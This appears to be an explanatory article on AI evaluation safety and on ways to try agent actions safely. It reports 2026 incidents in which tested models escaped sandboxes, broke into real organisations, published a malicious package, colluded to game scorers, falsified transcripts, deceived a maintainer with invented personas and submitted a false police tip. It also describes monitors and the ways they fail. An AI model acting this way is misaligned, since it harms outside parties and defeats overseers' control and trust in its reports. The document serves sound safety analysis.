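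That is encouraging, but improvements in aircraft and simulators over those years could also explain it. FAA crews usually fly an aircraft after the manufacturer's own pilots have explored its dangers, so their record is weak evidence about the risks of the manufacturer's earlier tests. The four people who died at Roswell are not counted in the FAA's record because they worked for Gulfstream, but Gulfstream used a risk process modelled on the FAA's.

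Some of these practices can be justified without accident statistics. Engineers can calculate the energy stored in a water-filled tank, and the timing of the symptoms in London shows that a two-hour wait would have spared most of the volunteers. The value of outside reviewers and formal hazard sheets is harder to establish, because it depends on whether people notice the right danger and are willing to delay a test because of it.

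## Have tests of AI systems caused real harm?

Yes. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into the computers of several organisations that had no part in the tests. The models copied private data and, in one case, deleted records. No physical injuries are known.

People near a pressure test can protect themselves by standing well back. For many evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, developers rely instead on a sandbox, a computing environment built to keep what happens inside it from affecting anything outside. The most dangerous evaluations involve AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser, over many steps. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the agent's task is to break into a computer system, so a gap in the sandbox can expose people outside the test to attack.

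### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. A research prototype that it had trained to be persistent and never meant to release caused most of the trouble, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model was also involved.

The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of the units that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained keys to its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied private data and put some of it in public repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and a customer's program running at a third.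 OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents did all this to score well on the test. In OpenAI's own runs, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the people who built the evaluation had said some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. An agent given an impossible task can only fail or cheat. OpenAI had also let some of these agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox.

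OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | Similar activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
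| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems | Staff stopped ExploitGym and, on 20 July, linked its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that the intruders were probably OpenAI's own agents.

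The signs in May were also a warning about the models. Some of the agents that began exchanging messages in July had trained during the weeks when agents could do this. OpenAI later found that models had sometimes earned rewards in training for bypassing restrictions, and that they probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on.

OpenAI has monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs of misconduct. It had used them mainly on its internal coding agents, and not on this evaluation. It estimates that the monitors it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but the alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came before the break-in, and staff let the evaluation continue or restarted it.

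### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day they found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations.

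All three happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to find secret data on a fictional company's network. Irregular, a partner of Anthropic, had built the exercises. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records.

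In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, so the outcome might have been worse if ordinary users had found the package first.

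The third model was an unreleased research prototype. The evaluation shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through the exercise. The model then scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for the machine and broke into another company's application.

The first search missed some transcripts. In August staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, most of them from work unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

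Anthropic initially reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of those three incidents happened in April, so the harm had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth incident, from January, had gone undetected for about seven. If OpenAI's agents had stayed in their sandbox, all four might still be undiscovered.

### An open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

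The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

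In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on somebody being alert.

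This began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. They were relying on general security monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor for the evaluation as it ran.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The gap probably reflects a real difference between the models, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions.

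### A false murder tip

Agents can also harm outsiders in evaluations unrelated to hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police responded that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". A more convincing tip might have wasted a detective's time or cast suspicion on someone.

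Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a badly protected server, or got round limits on data and browsing. Some involved US federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four break-ins. In most cases the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

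The set-up in Philadelphia is like testing mailing software on a real customer list. When a model is allowed to act on random live web pages, practising on a form can mean submitting it for real.

### Did the models know the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model acts as its developers intend. The models had been told they had no internet access, and such exercises often contain realistic detail, so Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" assumed that real companies were part of the simulation.

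By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming the models' behaviour. In September it published a longer analysis and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still believed that a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents.

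Mythos 5's behavior was the most concerning. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, and never seriously reconsidered. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the results as real after only 1% of its actions. It had described them as part of the simulation after 72%, and did not address whether they were real after the rest.

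This comparison is a little unfair to the model in the original run, because it had a reason to expect a simulation and the fresh copies did not. But the evidence should have outweighed that reason. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees five independent signs that are each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should now put the chance of being on the real internet at about 91%. Only a very faithful copy of the internet could account for all the signs, and such a copy is much less likely than a mistake in the prompt. The research prototype nevertheless concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

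Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When researchers added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It gave up its original way of publishing only when a line of output stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

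In another experiment, researchers inserted a message reminding the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. The effect faded quickly as the model carried on working:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The replays also weakened one of Anthropic's reassurances. In July it had pointed out that its most recent model, the research prototype, stopped when it identified its target as a real company. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

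Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A better prompt might therefore have prevented the most damaging incident.

These experiments have limits. The replays began partway through a run, after the model had already behaved badly, so it may have been continuing that behavior. In the longer replays, another AI model simulated the computers' responses. AI models also classified most of the results, and researchers could check only some of them. Anthropic tried to read the models' internal activity too. For 234 actions, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and 44 of these showed some internal sign that it represented the surroundings as real. But the tool that translates this activity into words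 can produce false details, and Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause in the model's training.

A false statement about the internet is a less likely explanation in AISI's case, since the institute had deliberately opened the connection and listed no such statement among the causes. It found that misconfigured prompts had sometimes led agents to wrongly believe they could not solve the task within its limits. But some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

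AISI's researchers then recreated the evaluation as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less marked results in models from other companies.

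No safe reconstruction can show whether a model would harm real people, because researchers could settle that only by exposing real people to it. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models do better. Training may have improved them, or they may be better at noticing that they are being tested.

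Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. This seems sensible, because a model that wrongly excuses its behaviour in a test can do the same in real use. The set-up errors gave the Claude models the chance to attack strangers, but the models took it and kept going because of their own faults. An evaluator can fix the set-up errors in weeks, but the models' faults matter more to anyone who plans to use such agents outside a sandbox.

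### The outside inquiry into OpenAI

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents was harder to excuse than that of Anthropic's. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

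The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. They joined in because they thought it would help other agents cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some gathered information for the group by running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI had trained the prototype to collaborate with other agents, and suggests in its report that this training led to the unauthorised cooperation.

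The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to find the answers to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many were already sure that their tasks were impossible and hoped to trick it. OpenAI also said that the tampering attempts it observed had not affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The two groups may have been looking at different records, but the discrepancy matters because investigators rely on such transcripts to find out what an agent did. Both groups agree that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people.

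The terms of the inquiry leave its independence open to criticism. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it commented on the structure, emphasis and tone. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. It therefore could not give an outside opinion on whether OpenAI should have acted in May.

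The investigators took no payment and published these terms themselves, which counts in their favour. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and, according to METR (2026), let them return for two days in August to work with a more complete set. Their findings about the agents are also unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that it had limited influence on the text.

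METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended.

### Why evaluators take the safeguards off

A company that tests a model with its filters on mostly learns what the filters stop. To decide how strong the filters must be, it also needs to know what the model could do if someone got past them. Evaluators therefore remove safeguards for much the same reason that French engineers switched off the speed control on their test train.

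After the break-in, OpenAI reran the evaluation with the instructions and software that accompany its models in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The version OpenAI tested in July, without these additions, was therefore much more dangerous than the one its customers had, and it was running where outsiders would have expected the tightest security.

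A second problem is that a realistic test may need internet access, which brings the agent into contact with people who never agreed to take part. Without access, the agent may fail at an attack that it could otherwise carry out, and the evaluator may then approve a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

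More convincing simulations are safer in this respect, but they can make it harder for a model to recognise the real world. If an agent meets 1,000 realistic fake companies for every real one, assuming that a company is fake will be right 99.9% of the time, but acting on that assumption could harm the real company.

Evaluators can measure what a model can do without removing every safeguard. Filters that refuse dangerous work distort the result because they block what the evaluator wants to measure. Rules about where the agent may work distort it much less, because an agent can still show that it is able to break into the target when its instructions forbid it to touch anything else. Anthropic and AISI both left out precautions that would have had almost no downside. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving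 people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Hugging Face and the other victims might accept that dangerous evaluations are justified in general, since criminals may one day use similar models against them. But that reason does not justify harm from an evaluation that could have produced the same measurements in a sealed environment.

### What evaluators changed

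Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It resumed them under practices that it follows itself and asks every organisation testing such models with reduced safeguards to follow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these practices.

The first is verified isolation. By default, a cyber evaluation should have no internet access, and someone should check this before every evaluation begins. The evaluator should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report any it finds. This test could itself go wrong, so Anthropic wants it done without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network control around its riskiest work, so that a single failure should not let an agent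 out.

Evaluators should also state the limits of a test as instructions. "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not a connection exists, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false if somebody misconfigures the network, and the model may draw the wrong conclusion. But an instruction at the start may not be enough. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, and in the replays a reminder had lost much of its effect after three turns. An evaluator could repeat the instruction at intervals, but would still need the sandbox.

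Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, and AISI has added similar checks. These checks address the main incentive to cheat, but they are difficult to do for the hardest tasks. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, and evaluators want some tasks that current models fail. They can be sure a task is solvable only if they have a working solution. They also have to keep it solvable throughout the run, which Anthropic's partner failed to do when its target shut down after 24 hours.

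Letting a model end its task may help when such checks fail. In the original evaluation, the research prototype could only keep searching after its target disappeared. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. Every time, the model did so within four turns of the target disappearing.

The fourth change is live monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into permitted and suspicious, to watch for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI previously had only general security alerts, and is now introducing monitors that can flag or block actions as they happen.

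Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can repeat its mistakes. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The company reports that its live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. Monitoring something the model's arguments cannot change, such as whether data is leaving the organisation, also helps.

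OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alarms. In June, its on-call staff let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule works like an abort criterion and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

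AISI also no longer gives its cyber evaluations open internet access by default, and says that each decision to allow it must be justified. AISI (2026) now holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic's first measures were aimed mainly at hacking tests, so they would not have applied to a model filling in forms on random web pages. Fortune reports that Anthropic responded to the false murder tip and similar cases by changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

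## How can an action proposed by an AI be tried safely?

Evaluators test what a model can do in general, but someone who uses an AI agent at work has to decide what to do about one proposed action, such as deleting old database records, changing a payment rule or heating a mixture in a laboratory. The best way to try the action depends on whether anyone can undo it, whether it affects third parties and whether the agent will repeat it.

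Undoing an action completely is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, require that someone has fully recorded the earlier state, that the agent already has the power to put it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act |
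| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then report it |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table that leaves a small trace when deleted | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing someone's access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

People can easily disagree about the class. Sufi rated 148 software tools, with an AI model suggesting most of the answers, and matched the pair's draft labels for only 75. Most of the other ratings were more cautious, partly on the assumption that outsiders might notice a change.

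If an action would affect third parties, such as customers, a trial of it may affect them too, so early trials should exclude them. A trial is more valuable when the action will be repeated. A ten-cent mistake hardly matters on one bill, but on 200,000 bills a month it comes to $20,000. If the agent will act only once, as with the single hospital's new software, a trial is useful only if it is less damaging than the action.

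### Reading the plan

A person or a second AI model can read the proposed action before anything runs. A careful reader may notice a missing step, the wrong target or a vague instruction, such as "delete inactive accounts" with no definition of inactive.

But the text of a command may not reveal what it does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe, for example, a programming agent that proposes a standard command for deleting temporary files and rebuilding a program. What the command deletes depends on a separate file. In one project that file lists only temporary files, and in another it lists the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which of these it will delete.

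Wu and colleagues tested several approval systems on 682 tasks in which an ordinary programming request could lead an agent to leak a password, delete data or do similar damage. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks without an approval system, and in 14.8 to 18.8% with each of five systems that judged commands by reading them.

A plan can also look right because the agent has seen too little. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two customers had that name. A reviewer who read only "cancel Sophia Silva's flight" would have had no reason to object. When the search showed one reservation but reported that two existed, the newest Claude and GPT models always looked at the other one and never cancelled. When it gave no sign of the second, they cancelled the one they saw in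 at least 93% of runs. In a simulated shop, older models changed the wrong customer's account in about a quarter of conversations when the search returned another customer with the same name first.

Reading a plan cannot break anything, but it can make people too confident in the plan.

### A dry run

In a dry run, software reports what an action would do without doing it. For example, a billing program might list every charge it would make. This can reveal wrong amounts, missing permissions or far too many customers. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) noted that Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, already offered dry runs. It suggested that other services do the same, so that people could preview an agent's actions before approving them.

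A dry run shows only what the program itself would do. In a billing system, for example, it would not show whether a bank would reject the charges or whether customers would misunderstand their bills.

The result can also go out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads that a dataset has passed its checks and is ready for use. The data may then fail a later check before the agent acts. It is better for the agent to recheck, just before acting, the particular facts that make the action safe. If it instead stopped whenever the record had changed, it would also stop when an auditor added a harmless note.

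A dry run can do harm if the dry-run setting covers only part of the system. Suppose the billing program applies the setting but passes its list of customers to an email program that does not. No customers are charged, but 200,000 of them receive receipts. The tester should first try the setting on one invented account with the tester's own email address.

### Simulated tools

Another option is to let the agent act but replace its tools with simulations. In 2023 Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools. If the agent tries to transfer money, the model generates a plausible bank response, and no money moves. The tester can see whether the agent does something risky, such as repeating a payment after an unclear error message. The tester can also make the simulated bank return such errors as often as needed, which is rarely possible with a real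 bank.

Wu and colleagues point out that a simulated call shows the effect the language model expects, which may differ from what the real code would do. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *EnvSimBench*. They gave seven language models the code of a tool and the complete state of the system before each call, which is more than many testers would have. On calls that changed something, the models predicted the new state correctly only 10 to 23% of the time, though their replies often looked right. One model reproduced the real tool's reply in 82% of these calls but got the new state right in only 21%. The models answered without extended reasoning, so models that reason first may do better.

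Imitations of a tool are much more accurate when they are based on good information about it. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a model that imitated software services passed 93% of comparisons with the real ones when it had their source code, but only 18% when it did not. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reports that imitations based only on documentation gave generic error messages where the real service gave specific ones. An agent may respond quite differently to "payment failed" than to "card expired".

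Some agents run a simulation before every step. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), an agent predicts the results of each action it is considering, discards those that look unsafe, and defers if none are left. The evidence that such predictions make agents safer is mixed. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models with a guard that blocked actions when it predicted harm. On software tasks, the guard raised every model's safety score by about 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used six times as much text. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks confirmed as safely completed rose for only one of the four models.

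Even the improvement on software tasks may not come from good predictions. When the researchers reversed the predictions for one model, its safety score rose from 85 to 90, while its score for completing tasks fell from 82 to 14. A guard can get a high safety score by blocking nearly everything. The predictions also tended to miss more risks when they covered more steps ahead.

Agents may also make poor use of accurate predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026), models could try moves in an exact copy of a game or robot environment before making them. Most did slightly worse on average with the copy than without it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the result suggests that better simulators alone will not be enough.

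Trying an action with simulated tools is harmless as long as every tool is simulated. If the tester leaves a real tool connected, the agent may use it freely, especially if it believes its whole environment is simulated, as some Claude models did in 2026.

### A copy of the system in a sandbox

Running the real software on a copy of the system shows what the code does. Wu and colleagues built CAPER, which saves a snapshot of the sandbox where an agent works and runs the proposed command there with the network switched off. It records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords and which outside addresses it tried to reach. A second AI model compares this record with the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

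With CAPER, 6.7% of the 682 tasks ended in harm. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a version in which the tool was harmless.

| What the approving model had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tools it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A prediction of the effects as well | 3.9% | 61.8% |
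| A record of the actual effects as well | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented at least as much harm as observation, but only by blocking most of the harmless tools too. People would soon switch off a safeguard like that. In one task, a user asked for a routine database update, but the command for it also deleted three tables. CAPER's record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the second model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

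A sandbox cannot show effects that depend on the outside world, such as a bank's response, or on a date the test never reaches. A step that is safe in the sandbox can also lead to an unsafe one later. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues based their guard on the results of running each action in a sandbox, agents still broke safety rules in later steps. CAPER's designers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked, and such an attacker could write a program that does no harm until it has left the sandbox.

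A copy of a system made for testing can itself do harm. If a tester copies a billing system along with its settings, the copy may contain real email addresses and working keys to the payment service. A message reading "Test: your account will close on Friday" could then go to real customers. The tester should remove the keys, replace the addresses and block the copy's network access, doing all three because any one may fail. Replacing names and card numbers also prevents thieves from stealing the real ones from the copy.

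Some systems let an agent work with real information but hold back its effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes the agent's changes in a shadow copy and holds its outgoing messages until the system has checked the whole task. Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a secret key, summarise it and post the summary to colleagues, with each step looking reasonable on its own. In 45 risky tasks, ordinary execution broke the rules every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of the violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Its designers chose the tasks, so it would probably do less well on unfamiliar ones.

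### The real system, with undo

Patil and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can often judge a result more easily than a plan. Their system, GoEX, therefore runs an agent's action first and then lets a person keep or undo it. Undo is reliable with many databases because they can treat a change as provisional until someone confirms it, though other users may have to wait. GoEX can instead use a language model to write a second action that reverses the first, and test the pair in a sandbox on a small invented database.

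If nobody can undo an action, GoEX tries to limit the damage. For example, an agent with permission to read email but not to send it cannot email a confidential file to the wrong person. GoEX chooses these permissions crudely, by looking for the name of a service in the user's request, and its designers presented it as a first step.

Trying an action on the real system reveals problems caused by real data and by other people using the system at the same time. But it can miss slow effects if the tester undoes the change too soon, and it can miss damage done by the undo itself. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, after which someone else changed another paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the decision to a person. In a similar database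 test, the undo deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would have found nothing wrong.

Undoing changes by returning software to an earlier state can also cause an agent to repeat an action. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money, after which a fault makes its software return to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The software no longer has a record of the transfer, so the agent makes it again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a second payment.

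Newer systems address parts of this problem. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory and its environment together, while keeping notes on the failed attempt. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action, so a reviewer can check them. But the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that systems able to reverse outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still.

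Being able to undo an action may also make agents less careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues told 13 older models that they could reverse an action and gave them a tool for doing so. Models that had previously held back acted more often, even though a second record also matched the request, leaving it unclear which one the user meant. Undo helps only if someone notices the mistake, but 11 of the 12 models that acted told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the cases where they acted.

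### A small real trial

The last option is to carry out the action for real on a small scale, with a few customers or a small amount of material. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before it starts, a person approves the samples it may use, the number of injections and the method. The agent can then continue without further approval, but the software checks everything it submits against those limits.

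A small trial is the only one of these methods that shows how real customers, banks or chemicals respond, but it easily misses rare flaws. If a payment rule fails for one account in 1,000, a trial with 100 randomly chosen accounts has about a 10% chance of including an affected account. It takes about 3,000 accounts to raise the chance to 95%.

Some dangers appear only at full size. A mixture that produces heat may stay cool in a 100-millilitre flask but boil over in a 100-litre vessel of the same shape. The vessel holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface area to lose heat through.

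Trying an action proposed by an AI can cause real harm, so the testers should begin with people who have agreed to take part, and should decide beforehand how they will correct any mistakes.

### A billing change for 200,000 customers

Suppose a phone company has 200,000 customers who each pay $30 a month in advance. It charges each customer on the day of the month they joined, and its AI agent proposes charging everyone on the 1st instead. To cover the gap, each customer would pay a one-off partial bill of $1 a day. Someone who joined on the 11th would pay $20 on the 11th and then $30 on the 1st. For simplicity, assume every month has 30 days and the same number of customers joined on each day.

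The company can restore the old dates and refund the money. But it cannot take back an email, and a refund may arrive too late for a customer whose rent payment has already failed. The change affects people who had no say in it, and a mistake could happen 200,000 times. The company therefore has good reason to run several trials and to leave customers out of the early ones. Each trial needs an abort criterion.

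| Trial | What the company does | Abort criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan | The finance department works out the bills for 20 unusual accounts by hand | The agent's plan gives a different amount, or has no rule for one of the accounts |
| Dry run | The billing program lists all the partial bills without charging anyone | A bill is below $0 or above $29, or the total differs from the finance department's own figure |
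| Simulated tools | An imitation payment service rejects some cards, and accepts other payments without confirming them | The system charges any customer twice |
| Copy in a sandbox | A full copy, with invented names and no working keys, runs three months of billing and then undoes the change | The copy tries to contact an outside address, or the undo leaves an unexplained difference |
| Real system with undo | Staff change the dates on 500 accounts with no payment due that week, hold all charges and messages, and change the dates back after a day | A charge or message gets out, or the undo erases something a customer changed in the meantime |
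| Small real trial | The company charges 50 employees who volunteered, then 1,000 randomly chosen customers whom it has warned and allowed to decline | Anyone pays the wrong amount, or complaints reach twice their usual rate |

Suppose the agent bills 2,000 customers by mistake because it overlooked that they had paid for a whole year in advance. The average partial bill is $14.50, so the dry run gives a total of $2.9 million for 200,000 customers. The finance department knows that only 198,000 customers owe anything and expects $2,871,000. The $29,000 difference reveals the mistake before anyone is charged. If the finance department had added up the agent's list instead, the totals would have matched.

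Each row of the table should end in a hold point. If a trial meets its abort criterion, the company should find the cause, correct the plan and start again from the first trial, because the earlier trials tested a different plan. The early trials are easy to repeat.

The last trial should run for at least one full billing cycle, and then long enough for complaints to arrive. Even if all 1,000 customers pay the right amount, the plan may still have a flaw. A flaw that affects 0.3% of accounts has about a 5% chance of missing all 1,000, and it would affect 600 customers in the full change. So the company should extend the change to perhaps 20,000 customers before including everyone. A flaw with the same 5% chance of going unnoticed in that larger group would affect only about 30 customers in the full change.

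A company with 50 customers would not need all this. It could calculate every bill by hand and telephone anyone whose bill looked odd.

### Can the agent design its own trial?

An agent often knows the details of its plan better than anyone else, so it may be well placed to suggest how to try it. But it may choose an easy trial, even if it is not trying to deceive anyone. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a system that picks actions by their predicted results can favour the actions it is too optimistic about. If an agent compares 20 equally good plans and makes random errors in judging them, it will usually choose one that it has overrated. It may also repeat its mistakes when it designs the trial. An agent that forgot about customers who paid in advance, for example, will probably not think of including them. A company also cannot assume that the choice of an easy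 trial is innocent, because OpenAI's agents have tried to trick the program that scored them.

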